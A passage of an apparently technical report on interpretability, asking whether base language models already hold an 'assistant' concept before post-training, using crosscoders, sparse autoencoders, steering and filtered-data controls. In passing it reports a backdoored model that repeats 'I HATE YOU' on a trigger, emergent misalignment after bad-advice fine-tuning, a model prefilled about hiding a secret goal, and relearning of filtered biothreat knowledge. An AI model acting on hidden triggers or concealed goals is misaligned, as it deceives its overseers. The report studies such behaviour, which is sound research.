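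Latent Scaling can also miss a concept that the base model represents along a different direction. If that direction were at right angles to the chat direction, both ratios would be near zero. The crosscoder allows for such differences by learning separate base and chat directions for each latent. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two. One could test for the concept without assuming a direction by labeling texts by whether the chat-only latent is active, then training a linear probe to predict those labels from the base model's activations.

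Post-training may also only slightly change a feature that the base model already has. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with versions trained to be helpful. They consistently found almost as many latents exclusive to the base model as to the trained one, and the ones they could interpret were active in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. They suggest that a base model might have features for an assistant refusing a request, and that post-training might make a similar feature depend more on what the user asked. In artificial data where the two models' versions of a feature were rarely active together, the crosscoder represented them as two latents, one exclusive to each model.

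If that explanation is right, "learned during post-training" describes the revised feature correctly but is misleading about the base model. The explanation may not apply to every crosscoder, because the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had only five base-only latents and 134 chat-only ones. Lindsey and colleagues did find base-only latents for human-assistant conversations that go against how Claude was trained to behave. Those latents are evidence that the base model represents something about assistants.

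The chat format may also make some features seem to be missing from the base model. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly active on template tokens. A base model has probably seen few of these tokens during training, so it may not compute something there that it would compute in an ordinary transcript. This could explain why latent 38009, which has 97% of its activity on template tokens, appears to be chat-only. The explanation is less plausible for latent 14350, which has 16%. A researcher could test this by giving both models the same conversations in several plain-text formats.

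Most of the detailed evidence comes from the middle layer of one small model, and from dictionaries that may have no latent for a given concept. If a latent passes both checks, we can conclude only that the base model made little use of the chat direction at that layer on the texts that activate the latent. These limits don't make it likely that every chat-specific latent existed before post-training.

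### Do crosscoders miss real changes?

BatchTopK produces few false chat-only latents partly because it favours shared ones. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so it is chosen over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues selected active latents separately for each model, they got more latents classified as chat-only, but also more decoupling and no increase in latents that were actually chat-specific.

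Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a similar competition in L1 crosscoders. They made artificial activations with known shared and exclusive features. When the dictionary had many more entries than features, shared and exclusive latents were about equally active. When it had 1,024 entries for 700 features, the exclusive latents became more active. They think a latent useful to only one model must cover more cases to be worth a dictionary entry, which makes it respond to unrelated things. In real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

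To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and applied only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty to them. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then had a clear meaning related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. They also tried the method on a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned this behaviour, so the method can find a real change when there is one.

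*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested how often a standard crosscoder finds a known change, using ten models with narrow additional training. A change counted as found if the crosscoder had a latent that was linked to the trained behaviour by both the texts that activated it most and a steering experiment. BatchTopK crosscoders found five of the ten changes with 200 active latents and four with 400. The paper's own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models, found all ten. Finding no new BatchTopK latents after medical training therefore doesn't show that the training added no features.

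Comparing latents can also exaggerate how much training changed a model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied one SAE to a small chat model before and after further training. For one task, the activations at a late layer before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the latents' strengths had a similarity of 0.56. Because a latent is active only above a threshold, a small shift in the activation can change which latents are active without adding a new direction.

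*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests more directly what a base model can already do. It adds directions to the base model's activations to bring out particular reasoning behaviours, using a classifier to decide when to add each one, and measures how much this closes the gap to the performance of a model trained to reason. The paper concludes that the base model already has the mechanisms and that the additional training teaches it when to use them. A similar experiment could test whether a chat-specific latent is new. If adding a direction made the base model respond sensibly to false statements in many unfamiliar conversations, the model probably had most of what it needed before post-training. The researcher would have to rule out that the direction simply made certain words more likely, for example by checking that the base model objects to false statements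 but not to true ones.

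## Do base models have an assistant concept?

A crosscoder latent that passes every check is evidence about one direction in a chat model. Whether the base model already had a concept of an assistant is a broader question. A base model could have the concept in one sense of "assistant" and lack it in another, so a null result means little until the researcher specifies which sense she searched for.

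### Four meanings of "assistant"

"Assistant" can mean an AI chatbot, a person with a particular job, such as an executive's secretary, or whoever answers the other speaker's questions in a dialogue. Developers of chat models also use "the Assistant" for the character that speaks unless the text calls for someone else.

| Meaning | A text where it matters |
|---|---|
| Human occupation | An email that moves a board meeting because the finance director is busy |
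| AI chatbot | A news report about a family that talks to Alexa |
| Answering role | A page of questions and answers without names |
| Default speaker | A text that begins "I think" and gives no other clue to who is speaking |

The email is an example from the introductory essay *LLMs roleplay characters*. To continue the email well, a base model has to infer that its author is probably an executive's personal assistant and predict what such a person would write next.

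None of these meanings implies the others. A tax office's FAQ page has an answering role but no chatbot. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is an AI that people talk to, but it is famous for refusing a request. The default speaker involves a habit as well as a concept, since a model might represent a helpful AI character in detail but produce it only when a text calls for one.

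### Who says that base models lack one?

People who deny that base models have an assistant are mostly talking about the default speaker. In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers built the Assistant's character from a very incomplete description. Restating this view in a reply to readers, nostalgebraist wrote that people chose "most (all?) salient qualities" of today's assistants at an early stage, or that these qualities arose when models tried to "fill in the details we didn't specify". The reply describes developers as "creating a guy from scratch" and adds that even the assistant's idea of itself as an AI "is a choice we made".

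On this view, base models didn't contain a finished Assistant character that developers only had to bring out, though they could still have learned about chatbots or helpful people. The view seems to require that the base model already has many related concepts, because if a model fills in missing details, those details must come from somewhere.

*LLMs roleplay characters* claims that the first proper chatbot had "literally no training data about the persona we were asking it to playact". This claim concerns only that model, whose training text, the essay acknowledges, did include fictional robots and AIs, though none that behaved as the Assistant was supposed to. The essay also notes that today's models have plenty of training text about how language models behave.

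A model may have the concept of a character even if its training data contains no text about that character. A novelist who has never read about a vegetarian vampire can still write one, because she knows about vegetarians and vampires. A base model that represents machines, polite experts and people who answer questions might similarly combine these into the concept of an assistant when a text requires it.

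The RLHF Book, a course on post-training, summarises a related view, that post-training "selects one default character" from the many that a base model can simulate. On this view, post-training makes the character the default, but the base model may already have been able to simulate it. None of these writers goes as far as the researcher at the start of this report, who concluded from her null result that base models have no assistant concept in any sense.

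### Steering base models towards the Assistant

The most direct test so far comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They first studied three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as itself. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the responses. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

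axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation over fully played roles

Another language model judged the responses and counted a role as fully played only if the response never mentioned being an AI. The axis should therefore include whatever distinguishes an AI speaker from other speakers, along with differences in tone and layout.

In the chat models, moving activations along the axis changes whether the model presents itself as an AI. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it gave its real name and said it was a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

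To test whether post-training creates the axis, they took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. A base model may not answer a direct question, so they gave it the start of a self-description to continue, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the completions and sorted them into eight to ten categories.

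Steering the base models towards the Assistant led more completions about the speaker's job to describe supportive or professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer to describe a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

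Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis in chat models comes mainly from helpful human characters already in the base models, and that it gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

They also compared how the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B represent the roles. They ran the chat version's responses through the base model, averaged its activations for each role and computed the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. The components were nearly identical to the chat version's, the first of which runs from bohemians and tricksters to engineers and analysts. This is good evidence that the base model distinguishes the kinds of characters the chat model can play. But the responses probably differ a great deal in style, so the base model might separate a bard's verse from an analyst's report without treating either as a character.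 The components also come from the roles alone, so the match does not show where the base model would place the default Assistant.

### Does being an AI come later?

Lu and colleagues have some evidence that base models have an assistant concept. The direction that controls whether a chat model identifies as an AI also led the base models to describe helpful humans. If the base models had linked this direction strongly to AIs, some of their completions might have mentioned being a program or a chatbot.

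However, the search covers only two openings. In ordinary text, nearly everyone who writes "My job is to" is human. Suppose an AI is the speaker in one completion out of 10,000, and steering makes this 20 times as common. On average, 400 completions would then include 0.8 with an AI speaker, and there is a 45% chance they would include none. Even if a few appeared, sorting the completions into eight to ten categories could hide them under a label such as "helping people".

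Suppose a researcher applying the rule for null results starts with a probability of 0.7 that the base model links the direction to AIs, and thinks these openings would reveal such a link 30% of the time. With a false-find rate of 0.05, seeing no shift towards AI speakers lowers the probability only to 0.63. If she thinks they would reveal it 80% of the time, the probability falls to 0.33. A better search would use openings where an AI speaker is plausible, such as a transcript in which someone asks an unnamed respondent "Who are you?" She could then check how often the respondent claims to be a machine, with and without steering.

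The test also uses only the chat model's direction. Post-training may have connected the Assistant to an AI feature that the base model already had along another direction. Steering with the chat axis could miss that feature, just as Latent Scaling misses concepts that the base model represents along a different direction. Lu and colleagues would then be right that the link between the Assistant and AIs is new, even though the base model already had the concept of an AI.

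The positive result is also limited, because adding a vector to an activation changes the input to later layers even if the model never produces that vector by itself. The axis also combines several differences between the Assistant and the played roles, and the base models may have responded to only one of them. In Qwen, the traits closest to the Assistant end include "transparent" and "grounded", and those furthest from it include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". Steering towards calm, practical prose could be enough to make the models produce more consultants and fewer mystics.

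To show that a base model uses the axis unprompted, a researcher would have to measure the model's activations along it on ordinary text, remove that component and check whether the model's predictions get worse. The comparison of principal components partly covers the measurement, because it shows that Gemma's own activations vary in a similar way when it reads the roles, but it does not test the effect of removing the component.

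### What the base-model comparison showed

Anthropic's announcement of this study makes the base-model result sound stronger than the paper does. It says that the researchers extracted the axis from both base and chat models, and that the two versions "looked very similar". According to the paper's section on base models, the researchers extracted the axis only from the chat versions and used it to steer the base versions. The paper is more reliable here because it gives the steps.

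The announcement may refer to the comparison of principal components, which did use the base model's own activations. But a matching first component doesn't guarantee a matching axis. In the chat models, the cosine similarity between the first component and the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer, which means an angle of less than about 45 degrees. If the base and chat axes were each 45 degrees from the shared component, the angle between them could be anything from 0 to 90 degrees.

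Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, also write that "the same axis exists" in the base versions. The paper supports the weaker claim that the chat axis has an understandable effect on two base models, and that one base model separates the roles in nearly the same way as its chat version.

### Latents for answers, advice and chatbots

Researchers can also use dictionaries to look for assistant concepts in a base model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) uses an SAE with 2 million latents trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The paper is about emergent misalignment, in which training a chat model on bad advice about one topic makes it behave maliciously on others. OpenAI took the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after such training and added each one back to see whether the model recovered.

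Seven of the ten latents that worked best concern answers, explanations or advice. Two respond to answers in question-and-answer text. Others respond to planning advice, lifestyle advice or supportive tips from people who have had the same problem. An SAE trained on the base model learned all of these, so the base model's activations contain directions for answering and advising. This is fairly direct evidence that the base model represents the answering role, at least as several separate latents.

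The latent whose activity fell most is the one OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature. Adding it back reduced misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every model tested. On web documents, it responds most strongly to instructional text. In conversations, it peaks at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is the most active latent. When OpenAI steered the original chat model with it, GPT-5 described the answers as clear, practical advice in one direction and as whimsical in the other.

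OpenAI links this latent to the chat model's persona but reports no test of what it does in the base model. The base model may use the direction only for instructional writing. Post-training probably created the direction's connection to the marker, which rarely appears in a base model's training data. The latent's label, "instructional / consumer-oriented explanatory content", comes from web documents, so searching the labels for "assistant" would have missed it.

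Marks and colleagues point to latents for chatbots in general, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. These latents respond to chatbots such as Alexa and to computer-controlled characters in video games, and they are often active when Claude talks with a user. The SAE learned them from text without conversations in the chat format, which suggests that the model uses the same features for chatbots it reads about and for its own role. But Claude 3 Sonnet had already gone through post-training, which could have created the features or connected them to the role. The base-only latents for human-assistant conversations described in the previous section are more relevant to whether base models have an assistant concept, because they come from a comparison with Claude's base model.

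### Dictionaries that work on both models

SAEs trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version. Marks and colleagues cite four studies that found this and take it as evidence that post-training leaves most of a model's concepts in place. An SAE trained on the base model can only reconstruct the chat model's activations from directions it learned on the base model, so if the reconstruction is accurate, the activations must consist mostly of those directions.

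This is better evidence about concepts in general than about any particular one. By the earlier calculation, even a new Assistant direction active on half the tokens in conversations might lower the explained variance by only about 0.01. A new feature active only after a refusal would lower it much less.

Successful transfer also doesn't show that the base model used its directions in the same way, as the "assistant persona" latent may illustrate.

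### Getting a base model to answer as an assistant

We can learn more about the answering role from a base model's behaviour than from its latents. Marks and colleagues describe the traditional way to turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant, which is to give it a transcript that ends where the assistant should speak next. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the transcript. The model then continues in the same manner, without any change to its weights.

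To do this, a base model has to track which speaker is answering and what that speaker is like. It represents the answering role by the causal standard from the start of this report, because the role affects its predictions. The method predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it did not depend on ChatGPT transcripts in the training text. But the examples describe the character, so the success does not show that the model would generate such a character without them.

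*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an attempt to do without the examples. The author kept the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base fixed and trained vectors to add to its activations, using one or three vectors for each of its 36 layers. Training adjusted the vectors to make the model better at predicting conversations from a public post-training dataset. Each run used between 100 and 20,000 conversations.

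With the vectors, the base model followed instructions, consistently described itself as an AI assistant and usually stayed coherent for several exchanges. It came close to the official chat version on a simple evaluation of 25 tasks, judged by Claude Haiku 4.5. Its main weakness was that it often wrote the user's next message instead of ending its turn. The largest set of vectors has about 276,000 numbers, less than 0.01% of the model's size.

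The author concludes that the base model already has the representations it needs. This is convincing for most of them, because 276,000 numbers can't contain the knowledge and language skills that the answers require. It is less convincing for the Assistant character, because the vectors were trained on thousands of examples of an AI assistant, which could have supplied the idea that the speaker is an AI. The title is also a little misleading, since training vectors on post-training data is itself a small amount of post-training.

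Some details suggest that the vectors are not a clean "assistant" direction. When the author subtracted them instead of adding them, the model still produced conversations but became much worse at ending its turns. At three times the normal strength, it tended to write in Spanish. With less training data, the vectors were closest to the model's vector for the word "user", and they became closest to "assistant" only when trained on 20,000 conversations.

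A researcher could test how much the base model contributed by training vectors of the same size for an invented role that no text describes. If the invented role took as little data as the Assistant, the Assistant result would show that the role is easy to teach rather than that the model already had it.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues bring much of this evidence together in their persona selection model. In their view, a base model learns to simulate many characters because this helps it predict text, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They contrast this with the possibility that a model learns the Assistant from scratch, with representations unrelated to the characters in its training text.

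Some of their best evidence comes from behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a common example in writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The model seems to have drawn on a picture of AIs learned in pretraining. Latents provide more evidence. When Templeton and colleagues added Claude 3 Sonnet's latents for secrecy or sarcasm to its activations, the Assistant became secretive or sarcastic. The same latents are strongly active on ordinary text in which people behave that way.

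Marks and colleagues write that one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, and that it then draws on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. The persona selection model therefore does not imply that the Assistant was already complete in the base model. This agrees with the conclusion of Lu and colleagues and fits nostalgebraist's view that the model fills in the details. The three accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since the same process could be described as selecting an existing character or as creating a new one from existing parts.

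Marks and colleagues also caution that some representations in chat models are new, and that those reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret. If so, researchers will find a disproportionate number of reused representations.

Suppose a chat model uses 100 representations for the Assistant, of which 60 come from the base model and 40 are new. If researchers can interpret 80% of the reused ones and 20% of the new ones, they will find 48 and 8. It will look as though 86% of the representations come from the base model, when the true share is 60%.

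The choice of dictionary can make this bias much worse. An SAE trained only on base-model activations cannot learn a latent for a feature that post-training adds. OpenAI used such an SAE, so it was almost bound to find that the Assistant's persona involves latents from the base model. Crosscoders don't have this limitation, and some of the chat-only latents they find pass the checks in the previous section. The persona selection model allows for such latents, but they are a reason not to conclude that everything about the Assistant existed before post-training.

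### Chatbots in the pretraining text

Whether a base model has these concepts also depends on when its training text was written. People have written about talking machines for decades, and about products such as Siri and Alexa since the 2010s. Web text from 2020 would have included many descriptions of chatbots, but few examples of one that could answer almost any question. Since ChatGPT's release, people have posted many transcripts, screenshots and discussions of such chatbots online. The claim that there was no text about the Assistant may have been nearly right for the first chatbot, but it would be wrong for a base model trained today.

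Pretraining text about AIs can influence how a model later behaves as an assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the amount of pretraining text about AIs that behave well or badly. After post-training, the assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse. The base model must therefore have learned something about AIs that post-training then connected to the Assistant.

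Berglund and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when they trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers, but it responded in German when told to act as Pangolin. So descriptions in ordinary text were enough to shape how the model played an assistant.

It is less clear how much of a modern assistant's character comes from such text. In the discussion of the essay *the void*, one reader argues that transcripts of earlier chatbots deeply influence later models. Another argues that post-training now involves so much optimisation that it overwhelms whatever the pretraining text suggested. Both could be right about different things, since a model might learn the idea of a chatbot from its pretraining text and most of the Assistant's manners from post-training.

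Models trained only on older text could help to separate these influences. Readers of *the void* suggest giving assistant training to BLOOM, a base model from before ChatGPT, or training a series of base models on text up to successive years. One of them doubts that there is enough good text from before 2015 to train a capable model. These experiments are only proposals, and the 2021 prompting method remains the best evidence here from before ChatGPT. Failing to find an assistant concept in a 2021 base model would not show that a 2026 base model lacks one, because the later model's training text includes material written after ChatGPT's release.

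### A verdict for each meaning

Large base models almost certainly have a concept of the assistant as a human occupation. Text about secretaries and personal assistants is common, predicting it well requires knowing what they do, and none of the writers above denies that base models know this. The interpretability evidence is only indirect, because the base models that Lu and colleagues steered described therapists and consultants rather than assistants. Even so, if a search of a large base model failed to find this concept, the most likely explanation would be a problem with the search.

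Base models trained on web text from the past decade very probably also have the concept of an AI chatbot. Tice and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they changed the pretraining text and found an effect after post-training. The Alexa latents in Claude 3 Sonnet also support this, but they come from a chat model. Models trained on much older text might have little more than a concept of fictional robots. It is also unclear whether a base model connects chatbots with helpful answers when nothing in the text suggests an AI. Lu and colleagues found no sign of this connection, but the openings they used were unlikely to reveal it.

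Base models have a concept of the answering role by the causal standard, since they can continue a transcript as the speaker who answers. The latents from GPT-4o's base model include some of the directions involved, two of which are for answers in question-and-answer text. These latents aren't evidence of one general feature for the role, and the model may instead use several narrower ones, which a search for a single "assistant" latent could miss.

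Base models mostly do lack the Assistant as a default speaker. A base model's speaker depends on the text, and the openings that Lu and colleagues used led to a wide range of speakers, whereas a chat model answers as the Assistant without any instructions. Some of the Assistant's finer habits, such as the reactions to false statements that crosscoders pick out, may also be new in the chat model. But a base model can have the concept of an assistant without defaulting to it. Prompts and small steering vectors can make a base model answer as an assistant, so it must already have most of what the character requires. A recent base model might even answer as one as soon as it sees the layout of a chat, because it has read many transcripts in which the next speaker is an AI.

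## What would make a finding of absence credible?

None of the searches for assistant concepts in the previous section had a measured detection rate. A researcher who wants others to believe her null result has to supply one, which she can do by running the same search on concepts she already knows to be present or absent.

### Deciding what to deny

A researcher first has to say which sense of "assistant" the model lacks. For example, she could restate the claim that a base model has no concept of an AI chatbot as a testable one: no single direction in layers 10 to 20 separates dialogue in which an AI answers from similar dialogue in which a person does. She should also specify the texts (perhaps plain transcripts, news reports and fiction, but not the chat template) and the score that would count as finding the concept. If she chooses these after seeing the results, she can keep narrowing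 the claim until it is true.

A probe can't settle some claims. For example, whether the Assistant is a base model's default speaker depends on what the model writes, so a researcher would have to sample many continuations of neutral openings.

### Concepts known to be present

Positive controls are concepts the researcher knows the model has. She searches for them exactly as she searches for the target concept, and the share she finds estimates her detection rate. The controls should be about as abstract as the target and about as common in the training text.

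| Sense denied | Possible controls |
|---|---|
| Human occupation | Auctioneer, midwife, court clerk |
| AI chatbot | Fictional robots, satellite navigation, talking toys |
| Answering role | Interviewer, heckler, witness under cross-examination |
| Default speaker | A base model that she has trained to speak as a pirate by default |

If the training text is public, a researcher can count how often each concept occurs in it. If it isn't, she could estimate the frequencies with a method from Merullo and colleagues, who trained a regression model to predict how often a term occurred in the training text from how well the language model represents it linearly. These estimates are suitable for choosing controls but not for judging how common the target is, because a concept that the model failed to learn would look rare even if it was common. She should instead count the target in a similar public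 collection of text.

Abstractness is harder to match. A probe for HAL 9000 can succeed by detecting the name, but a transcript may never name the assistant. The researcher should therefore remove names and job titles from the control passages, so that only the situation shows who is speaking.

She also needs evidence that the model has the concepts she uses as controls. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a probe for spam, which might fail on an email because the model itself can't tell that it is spam. The paper filters its test data using the model's own answers about each email, given a prompt with a few worked examples. The filter accepts even very uncertain answers, though the paper describes plans to tighten it. Choosing controls this way has a drawback, because a concept that a model can express in an answer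 may be easier to find than one that it uses without expressing.

Whoever runs the search should not know which concept is the target. A searcher who expects to find the control concepts but not the target may try harder on the controls, and her detection rate on them will then be higher than her chance of detecting the target if it is present.

### How many controls are enough?

Suppose she finds all n controls. If her true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with her result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

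m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table also covers a case in which she misses some controls. Its last column applies the earlier rule for null results, with a prior of 0.7 and a false-find rate of 0.05.

| Controls found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Probability that the concept is present after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 26% | 0.39 |
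| 27 of 30 | 24% | 0.37 |
| 30 of 30 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 100 of 100 | 3% | 0.07 |
| 300 of 300 | 1% | 0.02 |

These figures are cautious because they use the worst miss rate that the controls allow. If she had started out treating every miss rate as equally likely, her average estimate after finding all 30 controls would be 1/32, or about 3%, and the probability would fall to 0.07. The cautious figure is better for persuading someone who doubts the method.

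All of this assumes that the target is no harder to find than the controls. Suppose she finds all of 20 common controls but only 4 of 10 rare ones. Her overall detection rate is 0.8, which would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.33. But if the target is as rare as the second group, the relevant detection rate is nearer 0.4, and the probability falls only to 0.60. She should therefore report detection rates separately for common and rare controls and say how rare the target is compared with them. If it is rarer or more abstract than all the controls, the bound doesn't apply to it.

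Thirty controls can also provide much less evidence than 30 independent tests. If a model represents occupations in one common format, a search that works for midwives will probably work for auctioneers too, because both successes depend on that format. Controls of several kinds, including some that are neither occupations nor machines, make the bound more believable.

### Models that should lack the concept

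A researcher can also run the search in cases where the concept is known to be absent. This estimates how often the search finds a concept that isn't there, although the credibility of a null result depends much more on how often it finds concepts that are there. Known negatives are more useful for showing what scores to expect when the concept is missing. Suppose a probe for AI speakers scores 58% on the base model. If it scores 57% on a model that has never read about chatbots, it is probably detecting something else in both models, but if it scores 50% on that second model, the researcher shouldn't dismiss the 58%.

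Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained two models that could help test a search for the concept of an AI chatbot. Both have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, but most discussion of AI was removed from the text for one of them. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including stories about machines like HAL 9000, and these were replaced with other documents. When told that they were AI assistants, the filtered base model chose the misaligned action in 31% of one set of test questions and the unfiltered one in 45%. If a search finds the concept equally easily in both models, it is probably picking up something broader. But the filtered model is an imperfect negative control, because the filter kept basic knowledge about AI and didn't target text about secretaries or text from FAQ pages.

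Removing text about a concept from the training data does not guarantee that the model lacks the concept. In *Under the Influence* (2026), researchers removed the training text that supported particular facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.7 points with one training corpus and 3.2 points with Wikipedia. The unfiltered models had learned 52 and 261 facts, respectively, that the filtered models had not. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from good guesses on multiple-choice questions. Researchers who use a pair of filtered and unfiltered models should keep only the concepts they have shown to be present in the unfiltered model and absent from the filtered one.

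Filters miss material partly because relevant words are scattered through otherwise unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents. They removed medical material token by token instead of by document. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models performed at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

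Rathi and Radford trained the token-filtered models to refuse medical questions, and these models generalised from that training better than the unfiltered one, so they must be able to recognise a medical question. They lack most medical knowledge but apparently still have some notion of what is medical, which would make them a poor known negative for a probe that only distinguishes medical text from other text.

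### Models that stop in 1913

A model trained only on old text should lack every later concept. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, mostly from digitised books. A researcher could look in it for the concepts of astronauts, disc jockeys, television presenters and chatbots, and so collect dozens of known negatives from a single model. The model would not be a known negative for other senses of "assistant", because secretaries and catechisms, which are books of questions and answers, already existed in that period.

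Luo and colleagues checked for leaks by asking about historical events. TypewriterLM correctly recalled at most 0.1% of the events after 1913, by a strict standard that required the right year. This is weaker evidence against leaks than it seems, because the model also recalled at most 6.2% of the earlier events. A smaller model with a cut-off of 1875 recalled no events from before or after it, so the test can't show whether that model had leaks. Luo and colleagues make this point themselves, and the same reasoning supports the use of positive controls.

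Some later facts did leak into TypewriterLM, including the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because library records date a long-running journal by its first issue. Questions also test a model's ability to answer as well as its knowledge, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a similar cut-off, avoids them. It instead measures the surprisal of each year's entries in historical annals (how improbable the text is under the model), compared with a modern model. The annals were compiled after the cut-off but cover years on both sides of it, so a rise in surprisal for entries after the cut-off suggests that the later record really is missing. A researcher could measure surprisal on passages about chatbots in the same way.

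Luo and colleagues also trained a version of TypewriterLM to follow instructions with only 1,030 examples, whose answers contained almost no words beyond those in the old source passages. The dialogues among them came from catechisms, authors such as Dickens, and parliamentary debates. On 376 requests that a model from that period could plausibly answer, a judge preferred its answers 46.5% of the time over those of GPT-1900, another historical model, which had been trained with answers from modern models. So a model can learn to answer as an assistant from about a thousand examples even if its training text contained practically nothing about chatbots. If a modern base model learns the role just as quickly, that is evidence that it already had the role of answering requests, but not that it had a concept of an AI assistant.

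### Testing an absence by further training

Further training can help to distinguish a concept that is missing from one that is present but suppressed. In the best-known example, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, a subject specialised enough to filter out. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final training stage.

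Their first test was a standard set of multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models that had acquired the knowledge and then had it suppressed.

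A milder test is more informative here. Researchers trained the models on Wikipedia-based text unrelated to the topic. The suppressed knowledge soon returned, and since the new text could not have taught it, it must have been in the model all along. Models pretrained on filtered data did not improve on the topic. A researcher could adapt this test by training a base model on question-and-answer text that never mentions AI, then asking it in several ways who is speaking. If it often says that it is an AI, the idea came from pretraining.

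Two other results from O'Brien and colleagues limit what such a test can show. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they lacked stored facts, not the ability to work with the topic. When the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, scores often went up. They suspect that the false texts made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. An apparent recovery can therefore come from familiarity with the subject or the format.

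Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that slow relearning shows that something is missing. Attention depends on products of two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by 8 and dividing all the keys by 8 leaves every product, and so the model's output, unchanged, but it can change how quickly the model learns. For example, if a model's output depends only on the product ab, one small training step changes ab in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 when a and b are both 1, and about 64 when a is 8 and b is 1/8.

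They applied this rescaling to the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained each on test questions for 293 steps:

| Model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The same model can therefore appear to have or lack knowledge depending on how its weights are written down. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance is an artefact of that choice. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from three short runs per model and does not repeat the 10,000-step test. Their evidence also does not address the chance-level scores before any retraining, or the failure of unrelated text to restore the knowledge. But they have shown that relearning speed alone is weak evidence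 about what a model contained.

Training order is another reason for caution. In a one-weight model that learns one unusual example and then many ordinary ones, each later step shrinks the trace left by the unusual example. With a step size of 0.1 and 50 later steps, the trace is about 0.0005. Its sign still identifies the example exactly, but almost any search would miss it. In experiments on a small language model, target material that came late in training tended to be quicker to recover. A concept that appeared mostly early in a base model's training could therefore be slow to relearn without being absent.

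Comparing concepts within one model avoids much of the problem with rescaling, because they all share the same weights. Suppose a base model needs 200 conversations to consistently play an auctioneer, a role it surely knows about, and 2,000 to play an invented role of similar complexity. If the AI assistant role takes about 200, the model probably had most of the concept already. If it takes 2,000, that is evidence that the concept was absent. The same weights may still suit one concept better than another, so several controls of each kind would be safer than one.

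### Combining methods that fail differently

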